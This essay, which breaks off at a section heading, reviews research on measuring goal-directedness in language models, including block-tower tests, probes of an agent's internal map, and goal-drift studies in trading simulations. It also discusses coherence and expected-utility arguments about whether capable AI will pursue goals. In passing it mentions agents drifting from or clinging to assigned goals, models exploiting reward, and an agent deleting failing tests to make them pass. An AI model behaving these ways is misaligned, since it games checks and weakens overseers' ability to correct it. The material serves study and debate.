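Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can. If random choices would give 15 cm on average, full use of its abilities would give 18 cm, and its towers average 17 cm, it scores 2/3. A weak model can score 1 by doing as well as its abilities allow.

Everitt and colleagues used a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. Models could measure a block as often as they liked, but the readings were noisy, with a typical error of 10% of the block's height. Averaging four readings would halve the error. There were four main tasks:

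- **Information gathering:** measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them.
- **Cognitive effort:** given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- **Plan and execute:** solve the same problem and build the towers, while the software replaces 20% of actions with random ones and sometimes adds a distracting passage from Wikipedia.
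- **Combined:** do all of this without being told the heights.

The researchers tested each ability in a separate subtask to find out how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities. For information gathering, they asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average result over 10,000 simulations was the performance they would expect from a model that measured as carefully in the main task as in the subtask.

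They tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash from Google; GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI; and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. Most were not fully goal-directed. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them.

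The two best models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored only slightly below full goal-directedness, and the researchers could not rule out that they had reached it. *GDM paper*, an online commentary on the study, gives their scores as over 95% and GPT-4's as over 70%. It therefore draws a different conclusion from the researchers, that the tests are already too easy to show whether later models are more goal-directed.

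The scores measured more than ability. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than the other models when they also had to work out the arrangement. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on the information-gathering task when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but encouragement did not close the gap.

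The method assumes that a model that can do each part is also able to combine them. Everitt and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the models nearly always had the right general approach. They also gave the Gemini models the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so the length of the conversation was not the main problem.

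Later work on mathematics gives some reason to doubt the assumption. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), models solved every tested step of a problem separately but still failed the whole problem in 33–48% of problem families, even when given an outline of the solution. Combining steps may therefore be a separate ability, and a model that lacks it would look less goal-directed than it is.

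### What newer models might show

All eight models are now several generations old. By December 2026, the three companies' strongest public models were Gemini 4, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Nobody appears to have repeated the block tests on models like these. Models' abilities have grown, and in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) the best models already produced valid plans of several hundred steps. But greater ability raises both a model's actual performance and the performance expected if it used that ability fully, so it does not guarantee a higher score.

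*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models, including GPT-4o, on a wide range of tasks. Telling the models that a task was pointless reliably reduced their effort and the quality of their work. Promises of money and other encouragement had uneven effects. These results agree with Everitt and colleagues' finding on discouragement but are less clear on encouragement.

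Information gathering remains a weakness in some newer models. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B found only 28.5% of what there was to discover when told to explore freely, and reinforcement learning on tasks reduced this to 18.8%. Training a model to succeed at tasks can apparently make it explore less. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) attributes a similar failure to a lack of ability. Reasoning models often wrote that they intended to explore, but how strongly they stated this intention was almost unrelated to how much new ground their experiments covered. A model that gathers too little information may therefore be trying to gather more but doing it badly.

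### Looking inside the system

An agent with false beliefs about its surroundings can take a wrong step while still pursuing its goal. To detect such cases, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's actions with the beliefs its internal activity suggested. The researchers asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, to walk to a goal square in grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, with varying numbers of walls. The model could see the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time.

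The agent made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so its success did not depend on a familiar layout. When a locked door blocked the way, it completed the intermediate step of collecting the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. In another set of grids, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key 67.3% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than in matching grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to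 reach the goal did not fully suppress this association.

The researchers trained probes on the model's internal activity just before it began to reason, to reconstruct its picture of the grid. The best probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It was poor at finding walls, but it usually placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions. The researchers then worked out the best moves on each reconstructed map and compared them with the moves the model made.

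| Measure | Average across grid sizes |
|---|---|
| Moves that were best on the true grid | 87% |
| Moves that were best on the reconstructed map | 82.5% |
| Mistaken moves that were best on the reconstructed map | 57.9% |

So 57.9% of the model's apparent failures made sense given what it seemed to believe. An evaluator who looked only at behaviour would have counted them all against its goal-directedness. This figure should be treated with some caution. There are only four possible moves, so even an unrelated map would make some mistakes look sensible. The true grid also predicted the model's moves better than the reconstructed map did, which Arghal and colleagues attribute to treating the probe's best guess as the model's definite belief. Allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal raised the match above 87%, but it also made more moves count as correct.

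The researchers could also decode some of the model's plans. A probe applied to the model's activity before reasoning predicted the next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. After reasoning, the probe was better at predicting the next move (66.5%, up from 41.5%) but worse at predicting sequences of five or more. Reasoning seemed to make the model's activity reflect the overall route less and the immediate step more.

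Probes show that information is present in a system, but the system may not use it. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's activity, its choices changed only if they altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Altering a single layer where the probes had read the map had no effect. The study therefore gives good evidence that the model represents where it is and where it is going, but weaker evidence that these representations guide its steps.

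### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Some of its objections concern behavioural measures. In a grid with no cheese, every path is equally good for finding cheese, so a searching mouse looks the same as a wandering one. MEG is 0 for both. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the maximum score in that grid, so the measure treats all behaviour there as equally directed at cheese. MacDermott and colleagues can reply that a score represents evidence, and that such a grid provides none. Adding cheese would make it possible to tell the two mice apart.

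A harder problem is how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger. Further tests, such as feeding the mouse first, can rule out some descriptions, but any set of tests will leave more than one. In practice, an observer only needs to distinguish descriptions that lead to different predictions. The goals "get the tests to pass" and "make the program work" can produce the same behaviour for weeks, then different behaviour when the agent has a chance to delete a failing test.

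When two mice compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out. This seriously hinders exact measurement when many agents interact, but it does not show that the mice have no goals. Rajcic and Søgaard agree that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

They also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tested whether a classifier could identify a network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance. This result counts against looking for one signature of a goal in the raw weights of many networks, but much less against probes like those of Arghal and colleagues, which read the activity of a single model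 while it works.

Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese at all. Altering the surroundings can reveal this too, because a mouse that passes white cheese to reach a yellow sponge was looking for yellow things. Probes and behavioural tests therefore work best together, since each can correct misreadings of the other's results.

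Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) similarly argues that whether something counts as an agent depends on prior choices, such as where to draw the boundary between the system and its environment. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective.

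A measurement can depend on a frame of reference without being subjective. A train's speed depends on whether the observer measures it against the track or against another train, but it has a correct value once the observer has chosen. Likewise, observers can agree on how reliably a coding agent gets tests to pass across a stated range of disturbances. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions. They prefer to observe agents in realistic simulations, though they admit that a simulation's usefulness depends on how closely it resembles the way people will later use the agents.

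### Given goals and persistent goals

Everitt and colleagues measured only how well models pursued a goal stated in the prompt. A model could score 1 on building towers without pursuing that goal in its next conversation. It could also score poorly because it was pursuing another goal, such as giving short answers, which its training may have rewarded. Predicting an agent's behaviour over many tasks requires knowing which of its goals come from the prompt and which it pursues regardless of the prompt.

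A system can keep a goal within a single run, across a change of instructions or across separate conversations. Most scales measure persistence within a run. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), for example, gives 0 to a purely reactive system, 2 to one that keeps a goal within one context and 3 to one that keeps it despite distractions. Losing a goal during a run is called goal drift. In *Technical Report* (2025), Arike and colleagues tested for it in a stock-trading simulation, and every agent drifted to some degree.

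In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The instructions told each model to maximise profit, while messages during the run pressed it to favour companies with low emissions. Over 30 steps, only the oldest model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted noticeably. But when the other models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. The models' apparent commitment to profit therefore depended partly on whether earlier actions in the run had served that goal.

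In another test, Menon and colleagues let models pursue profit for 15 steps, then edited their instructions to say that the goal was to minimise emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, while Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. These two models may have only been imitating the earlier steps, which were still in the context, rather than showing a persistent goal. Menon and colleagues also point out that an agent that resists drift is more reliable when its goal is the right one but may be harder to correct when it is not.

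A goal that persists across prompts should affect behavior in new conversations that neither mention it nor contain a record of it. If an agent had a lasting aim of keeping its programs simple, it would simplify code in unrelated projects, find other ways to do so when the usual ones were unavailable, and give up something else to achieve it. Researchers can also let the model choose its own goal. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), people mostly chose goals that let them learn broadly and progressively, while some models exploited the reward and others did badly throughout. A model's skill at pursuing assigned goals is therefore a poor guide to how it behaves when it has to choose its own.

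GPT-OSS-20B's attraction to useless keys shows how hard it is to identify persistent goals. The prompt gave the model no reason to collect keys, so the tendency probably came from training. By Kenton and colleagues' criterion, a habit of moving towards keys counts as a goal of having them only if the model would behave differently when its actions had different effects. For example, if touching a key made it vanish and pressing a button delivered one, a model with that goal would learn to press the button.

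### Goals without full coherence

None of these measures requires a system to have fully coherent preferences. Orseau and colleagues' triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. It also did when it turned from one balloon towards another halfway through, provided that the agent explanations allowed for occasional changes of goal. Kenton and colleagues ask only whether a policy would adapt. The mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time has a positive MEG score. A model that reasons badly can get the maximum score on Everitt and colleagues' formula.

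To pursue a goal, a system needs consistent preferences about that outcome, but its other preferences can conflict. For example, a coding agent might prefer date format A to B, B to C and C to A. A trader could exploit this cycle, as in Goldstein's money pump. But if all three formats pass the tests, the agent can still make the tests pass across a wide range of disturbances, so its score for that goal won't drop. The score would drop if the agent preferred passing tests under one wording and failing tests under another, because the goal would then no longer predict what the agent did.

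## Whether being rational entails pursuing goals

A coding agent can get tests to pass even though some of its preferences conflict, so a system can pursue a goal without being fully coherent. Many forecasts about advanced AI rely on an inference in the other direction, from coherence to goals:

1. If an agent's preferences are incoherent, someone can exploit it by offering trades that it will accept and that together leave it worse off for certain.
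2. Highly capable agents will avoid exploitation.
3. So the preferences of highly capable agents will be coherent.
4. An agent with coherent preferences acts as if it were maximising expected utility.
5. An agent that maximises expected utility pursues goals.
6. So highly capable agents will pursue goals.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, traces the argument to a 2007 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro claimed that an agent can avoid "vulnerabilities", which make it lose resources for nothing, only if it chooses as an expected-utility maximiser would. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed the idea. He describes a large family of "coherence theorems", according to which an agent either behaves as if it had consistent probabilities and utilities or defeats its own purposes. The argument is attractive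 because it seems to let people predict the behaviour of machines that nobody has built yet, assuming only that those machines won't throw away things they want.

### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves

The step from coherence to expected utility rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. An agent weakly prefers one lottery to another if it either strictly prefers it or is indifferent. The theorem has four axioms:

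- **Completeness.** For any lotteries L and M, the agent weakly prefers L to M, or M to L, or both.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent weakly prefers L to M and M to N, it weakly prefers L to N.
- **Independence.** If the agent strictly prefers L to M, it still does when someone mixes each of them with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should prefer a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.
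- **Continuity.** If the agent strictly prefers L to M and M to N, then some gamble between L and N is good enough to beat M, and another is bad enough to lose to it.

An agent's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a function u, giving a number to each outcome, such that

L ⪰ M if and only if Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω)

where ⪰ means "is weakly preferred to" and L(ω) is the probability that lottery L gives to outcome ω. Each sum is a lottery's expected utility. As *Math for AI safety* notes, the function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, much like a temperature scale.

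Suppose someone prefers a concert to a film, and a film to staying at home. Let the concert have a utility of 1 and staying at home a utility of 0. If the person is indifferent between the film and a gamble with a .7 chance of the concert and a .3 chance of staying at home, the film has a utility of .7. The theorem then implies that they will choose the film over an even chance of the concert or staying at home, because that gamble has an expected utility of only .5. With ten outcomes there are 45 pairs and infinitely many lotteries, but ten utilities are enough to determine every choice.

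The theorem does not involve traders or losses, and it does not require the agent to calculate anything. It also puts no limit on what the outcomes are or which of them the agent prefers. An outcome could be a number of paperclips or the whole history of the universe.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah imagines a world without chance, in which an agent can predict exactly what each action will lead to. The independence and continuity axioms then place no constraints on the agent, and the remaining axioms require only that it rank outcomes consistently. If coherence led to dangerous goals, it should still do so in this world, but it is hard to see why an agent that ranks its options without cycles would therefore try to change the world.

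### The twitching robot

Shah denies that maximising expected utility implies pursuing goals. His main example is a robot that just twitches, perhaps because its motors are connected to a random number generator. Its behaviour perfectly maximises the utility function

U(h, a) = 1 if the robot would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

where a history is everything that has happened so far. Over 100 steps, the robot scores 100 and any other behaviour scores less. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes it as a creature that wants to make the right twitch in each exact situation, with no regard for the consequences.

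Shah's twitching robot is not trying to twitch as much as possible. A robot with that goal would have reason to protect itself and secure a supply of electricity. If Shah's robot breaks down, breaking down at that moment turns out to have maximised its utility function.

The same construction fits any behaviour, including the circular trades in a money pump. Grace gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up back home with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited the traveller, who wanted the trip. Likewise, an agent that pays to swap an apple for a pear, the pear for a quince and the quince for an apple may like that sequence of swaps.

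Since all behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed, maximising expected utility cannot by itself imply having goals.

Shah still thinks people are likely to build AI systems that have goals. He also expects an agent that explicitly calculates a utility function to pursue goals in most cases, because such a function has to be fairly simple. But he argues that the reason for expecting goals has to come from something other than the theorem.

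### Limiting what utility can be about

Some readers of Shah's essay replied on the forum LessWrong that Yudkowsky meant preferences over states of the world, such as who has which fruit and how much money, and not utility functions over whole histories. Suppose an agent starts with an apple and $10, pays a cent for each of three swaps, and ends with an apple and $9.97. If its utility depends only on its final state, and it values money, it cannot have wanted that result. This restriction also rules out the twitching robot's utility function, which depends on the robot's history and actions. An agent that maximises a function of world states tries to bring about some states rather than others, which is close to what people ordinarily mean by having a goal.

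Shah agrees that the restriction makes the argument much more informative, but he points out that the theorem does not require it and applies equally well to states and histories. Even the restriction to states may not rule out the twitches, since a sufficiently detailed description of the present includes traces of the past, such as wear on the robot's motors. The restriction may also exclude too much, because people care about how outcomes come about. A runner who wants to win a race fairly does not get what she wants by cheating, even if she gets the same medal.

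Another reply is that a system pursues goals if the shortest accurate way to predict it is to treat it as a utility maximiser. This test correctly classifies the robot as not pursuing goals, because a program that predicts it by printing "twitch" over and over is much shorter than one that models the whole world and then works out which action has a utility of 1. The test also resembles Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices. But whether a system has goals then depends on evidence about that particular system, and the general claim that capable agents are coherent plays no part in showing that it has them.

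A more recent reply is based on training. Reinforcement learning scores an AI system by its results. A system that goes round in circles wastes time and resources and scores lower, so training should remove any tendency to make circular trades. This is a good reason to expect current AI agents to have goals, but it adds to the original argument the premise that training makes outcomes matter to the system. That premise provides most of the case for goals without any appeal to coherence.

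### Coherence as a pressure

Grace accepts that coherence does not logically require goals but thinks it can make them more likely. She also distinguishes being coherent from looking coherent, because an observer can always find a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour, even if the agent's internal preferences conflict. She compares this to two couples sitting in parked cars. The first couple is happy to stay. The second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second is more likely to drive off once the couple settles the argument.

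In another of her examples, an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and cannot attend the morning classes. The assistant might have wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But if it wants its user to have a good membership and to save money, and just weighs these aims differently in different comparisons, it has a reason to change.

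Grace describes three ways such a reason could affect an AI system: the system could reform itself, the process that produces it could make it more coherent, or coherent systems could outcompete incoherent ones.

For a system to reform itself, four conditions have to hold, according to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which Grace also wrote:

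- The system can detect the incoherence.
- The likely losses are large enough to be worth attending to.
- The prospect of loss motivates it to become coherent. A system with circular preferences might instead conclude that losing money is good, since each trade that led to the loss was good.
- It can change its own preferences.

Current language models do poorly on the first and last conditions. A model that gives conflicting answers in separate conversations normally cannot detect the conflict, and it cannot rewrite its own weights on demand. An agent with stored notes does better, because it can record a rule such as "always use the same date format" and follow it later.

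The process that produces the system is a more promising route to coherence for language models, because developers can detect incoherence that a model cannot and train against it. They also have their own reasons to do so. In Grace's example, a person refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, but their AI buys one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The AI's preferences may be coherent, but the person and the AI together have done badly. However, these reasons push developers to make the AI serve them or its users, and to remove incoherence only where it interferes with that.

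Competition should favour coherence when waste is a serious disadvantage. Grace imagines a company that keeps changing its chief executive. One week it tries to expand into textiles, and the next it tries to cut everything outside its main business. A rival with one consistent plan would probably do better. But competition selects for coherence together with other traits, so a slightly inconsistent AI agent that writes better programs will still beat a consistent one.

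If these pressures make a system more coherent, Grace expects them to make it more goal-directed too. Suppose a system will trade a red ball for anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls, depending on how someone presents the deal. It is more likely to settle on a rate of about twelve than to develop an unrelated goal, so it will have roughly the same aims as before but waste less in pursuing them. Similarly, a system that starts out pursuing money or clicks is unlikely to turn itself into a twitching robot.

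Grace does not claim to know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Hundreds of thousands of years of evolution and culture have not made people coherent, although engineers sometimes achieve quickly what evolution has not.

In the discussion below Grace's essay, she and Shah largely agree once she separates weak goals from strong ones. A system has weak goals if it at least sometimes has some drive towards certain outcomes, and strong goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Pressure towards coherence can turn weak goals into strong ones, but Shah's doubt is about the earlier step, from being intelligent to having even weak goals. He questions, for example, whether GPT-3 cared about anything, and notes that Google Maps is good at planning routes but does not try to get anyone to a destination.

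In the same discussion, the AI researcher Richard Ngo compares expected utility to the "health points" of a video game character, who dies when they reach zero. Someone could prove theorems about health points, and they have some connection to real health, but a doctor would make little progress by trying to design an artificial liver with as many of them as possible. Grace's argument depends on internal preferences, and nobody has explained exactly what those are in a real system. Probes and interventions on a model's internal activity may help researchers identify them, but until then it will be hard to tell whether the pressure Grace describes applies to a given model.

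### Preferences with gaps

Thornley objects to an earlier step, the claim that anyone can exploit an agent whose preferences break the axioms. He finds that none of the results cited as coherence theorems proves this claim. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not involve losses, and the others fail to prove the claim for different reasons.

| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
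| Savage's theorem | Preferences that meet certain axioms fit some set of probabilities and utilities | Any mention of losses |
| Dutch book arguments | Credences that break the laws of probability allow a guaranteed loss | Any limit on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Preferences and losses |
| Complete class theorem | If no other policy is at least as good in every circumstance and better in some, the policy maximises expected utility | A reason to have complete and transitive preferences, which it assumes |

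Philosophers have tried to support the axioms with money pumps, but Thornley argues that these fail for completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. An agent that has to choose between two options may instead have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, where it neither prefers one nor is indifferent. Improving one option slightly distinguishes a gap from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot if it gains a dollar. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album has a preferential gap if they have no preference and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't create one.

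Suppose an agent has option A. It prefers A to a slightly worse version, A-minus, but has a preferential gap between B and each of them. If a trader offers to swap A for B, the agent may accept, since it does not prefer A to B. If the trader then offers to swap B for A-minus, the agent may accept again and end up with A-minus when it could have kept A.

However, the agent's preferences do not require it to make both swaps. Thornley proposes that it never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up A, it then refuses A-minus and keeps B. This is consistent with its preferences, because it does not prefer A-minus to B.

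Thornley shows that the policy works more generally if the agent knows which trades are coming, can predict its own later choices, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent gives up A for a choice between B and C. It would do this only if at least one of them was no worse than A. The policy could cause trouble only by forbidding B, because B is worse than A, when C is even worse than B. But then, by transitivity, both options would be worse than A, and the agent would not have given up A.

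An agent with preferential gaps can therefore avoid this kind of loss, even though no single utility function represents its preferences. This also affects the arguments for the other axioms, because the most careful money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity, given by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, all assume completeness.

Defenders have several answers. Shah offers a small coherence theorem: if an agent puts a price on every possible swap, and no series of trades can take its money and leave it with what it started with, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepts the proof, but the theorem rules out only cycles. It doesn't rule out gaps in preferences, because it assumes an agent that can price every swap, and such an agent has no gaps.

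*Why Not Subagents* argues that agents with gaps in their preferences miss out on gains and will therefore tend to fill those gaps. John Wentworth, who wrote it, had earlier defended incomplete preferences, but an argument from Nate Soares changed his mind. Suppose John and David order pizza together and each can veto any change. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. The pair therefore prefers pepperoni to mushroom and has a gap between anchovy and each of the others. If they have mushroom and can get pepperoni only by first swapping to anchovy, John will veto the first swap. They could do better by agreeing in advance that John will sometimes allow the first swap and David will sometimes allow the second. Such agreements make the pair's preferences more complete.

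Thornley replies that the pair loses out only because it considers one swap at a time. An agent that looked ahead would see that anchovy leads to pepperoni and make both swaps, without filling any gaps. A short-sighted agent would not know what it had missed, so it would have no reason to change. A far-sighted designer could fill the gaps, but this helps only if the designer knows which opportunities to expect. Suppose that choosing B leads to an improved version of A in half of cases, and choosing A leads to an improved version of B in the other half. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of missing an improvement is .5p + .5(1 − p) = .5 whatever p is, so always choosing A or always choosing B would not help.

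Another criticism is that Thornley's policy gradually fills the gaps in an agent's preferences. Each time the agent turns down an option, it rules out everything worse than that option, so its later choices look more and more like those of an agent with complete preferences. This may happen over a long series of related choices, but it is no reason to expect the agent to have complete preferences at the start.

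Thornley's objection weakens the case that rational agents maximise utility more than the case that they pursue goals. The agent in his example prefers A to A-minus and may go to great lengths to get A. Its preferential gap between A and B does not stop it from pursuing either.

### Whether capable agents would avoid exploitation

The argument also assumes that capable agents will avoid exploitation. *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, a 2025 paper by the philosopher Adam Bales, examines this premise. Bales thinks that developers' efforts to make AI systems competent will remove some exploitable preferences, since exploitable systems seem less competent, but that removing them all would probably not be worth it.

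The benefits of coherent preferences are smaller than they seem. Preferences that are exploitable in theory do no harm unless another party knows about them, wants to exploit them and has the right things to trade. Coherence also does little to prevent most real exploitation, because fraudsters rely on false information and blackmailers on threats, and both methods work on people with perfectly consistent preferences.

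Making an agent coherent also has drawbacks. Developers who work on making a system's preferences consistent have less time to improve its performance at tasks such as spotting fraud. Exact expected-utility calculations become unmanageable when an agent distinguishes many possible states of the world. And an AI that designs its own successor may not want the successor to be coherent. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It can remove the cycle by reversing the last preference, so that the successor prefers A to C. The successor will then pay to swap C for A, which the original AI regards as paying to make things worse.

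Bales points to organisations that have succeeded despite being exploitable. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, as in Condorcet's paradox. Boards still vote this way in highly competitive markets, so either the cycles do little damage or voting has advantages that outweigh it. The example is suggestive but not decisive, because a board can also avoid trouble from cycles by keeping minutes and refusing to reopen old decisions.

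He adds that nobody has found a true money pump against agents that violate continuity. Such an agent might pay a cent to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and also pay a cent to avoid a 1% or .01% risk. That may be unwise, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because each payment lowers the agent's risk.

Defenders can answer that AI systems need only approximate a utility maximiser, especially in the situations they meet most often. Yudkowsky also argues that people should not expect to find exploitable mistakes in an agent much cleverer than they are, because the agent would have found them first. Bales accepts a weaker premise of this kind, that AI development will push systems towards coherence, most strongly where exploitation is a real danger. Making useful predictions from this still requires specifying what the system's utility function is likely to be about. Bales suggests that once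 people know that much about an AI's goals, they may learn more from the goals than from the formal model.

### Systems shaped by training

Some steps of the argument fit language models better than others. People can exploit incoherent models, as Andrews and Sarkar's study of stock forecasts showed. But the model's operator loses the money, and the model itself loses nothing it wants unless it wants money.

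The premise that capable agents avoid exploitation is weaker for language models, because it suggests an agent that notices its losses and changes its behavior. Training changes a model's weights according to its score, so it removes incoherence only where incoherence affects the score. If no training task involves a trader who offers a cycle of swaps across separate conversations, training does not directly teach the model to resist such a trader. A model can therefore become very good at programming and still be easy to exploit on questions about stock prices.

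The inference from coherence to goals is the weakest part of the argument. Reinforcement learning on whole tasks gives a much more direct reason to expect goals, because it rewards a model for bringing about results such as a working program. The model may then become coherent as a by-product, to the extent that conflicting choices spoil the result. But the reward need not become the model's goal. *Math for AI safety* cites experiments in which trained systems pursued a different goal once their surroundings changed. It adds that no theory yet predicts a system's effective utility function from its training.

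### Utility maximisers and active predictors

*Math for AI safety* contrasts two mathematical pictures of an agent. In the picture from economics, an agent has beliefs and a utility function and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. In the picture from neuroscience, an agent is an "active predictor". Instead of a utility function, it has a goal distribution g, which gives a high probability to the observations it would like to receive. The surprise of an observation x is −log g(x), so unwelcome observations are surprising. The agent chooses the policy with the lowest score on

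Σ E[−log g(xₜ)] − Σ I(zₜ; xₜ)

where xₜ is the observation at time t, zₜ is the hidden state of the world, E is the average the agent expects under that policy, and I is how much it expects the observation to tell it about the hidden state.

Suppose a creature's goal distribution assigns probability .9 to feeling warm and .1 to feeling cold. The creature expects to feel warm with probability .95 if it wears a coat and .5 if it doesn't. Its expected surprise, calculated with natural logarithms, is .95 × .11 + .05 × 2.30 ≈ .22 with the coat and .5 × .11 + .5 × 2.30 ≈ 1.20 without it. If both choices are equally informative, it puts on the coat.

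If utility is the sum of log g(xₜ) over time, minimising expected surprise is the same as maximising expected utility. The main difference between the two pictures is the second term, which makes an active predictor value information for its own sake, whereas a utility maximiser values it only as a means. The goal distribution is also essential, because without it a creature that tried only to make its own predictions come true might shut itself in a dark, quiet room, where nothing surprising happens.

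A pre-trained language model predicts text, but it is not an active predictor, and nothing in its training objective supplies a goal distribution. An active predictor can reduce its surprise either by changing its beliefs or by changing the world, and pre-training offers only the first option. The model's average surprise at human text equals a fixed amount, which reflects how unpredictable human writing is, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Training reduces the divergence, but the text is already written, so nothing the model outputs can make it easier to predict.

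Reinforcement learning introduces something like a utility function. When developers penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier version, the training has an ideal distribution over replies, and the logarithm of that distribution can serve as a utility function. If raters score single replies, however, this function ranks the model's own words, much as a utility function for a robot that only twitches would rank its own movements. It ranks outcomes in the world only if the reward depends on them, for example on whether a program passes its tests.

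The active-predictor picture does not make the inference from coherence to goals valid. In the *Math for AI safety* version, the goal distribution covers only observations and stays the same at every step, so it cannot reward one particular sequence of twitches. But this is an assumption in the model, like the restriction of utility to world states, and someone still has to show that a real system satisfies it.

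### Goals in agents that break the axioms

People regularly pursue goals while violating the axioms of expected utility theory. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both choices. If winning nothing has utility 0, $1 million has utility 1 and $5 million has utility x, the first choice requires 1 > .89 + .10x, so x must be below 1.1. The second requires .10x > .11, so x must be above 1.1. Someone who makes both choices violates the independence axiom but may still pursue the goal of getting rich.

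Pursuing goals well may constrain a system's beliefs more than its preferences. *Math for AI safety* describes a theorem by Richens, Everitt and Abel showing that if an agent can achieve a wide range of goals with many steps, an algorithm can use its policy to estimate how likely each action is to have each effect. For goals made up of n smaller goals in sequence, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so going from 4 smaller goals to 400 reduces it to about a tenth. The theorem doesn't show whether the agent stores this information as an internal model. But an agent that was badly wrong about the effects of its actions could not achieve so many different goals, whereas an agent with Allais's preferences could.

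## Whether models' preferences are coherent and guide what they do

People can pursue goals while violating the axioms of expected utility theory, and language models might too. How coherent models' preferences are, and whether they affect behaviour, are questions for experiment. Discussions of the results often run together three claims:

1. **Fit:** a utility function describes the model's choices between outcomes.
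2. **Stability:** the same function still describes them when the wording or setting changes.
3. **Influence:** the preferences change what the model does when nobody asks about them.

A film critic could rank a hundred films without contradicting herself and give the same ranking a month later, yet watch whatever is on television. Similarly, a model's preferences could be coherent and stable without guiding what it does. Forecasts about AI depend mostly on whether preferences guide behavior, but the best-known evidence is about whether they are coherent.

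### Fitting a utility function

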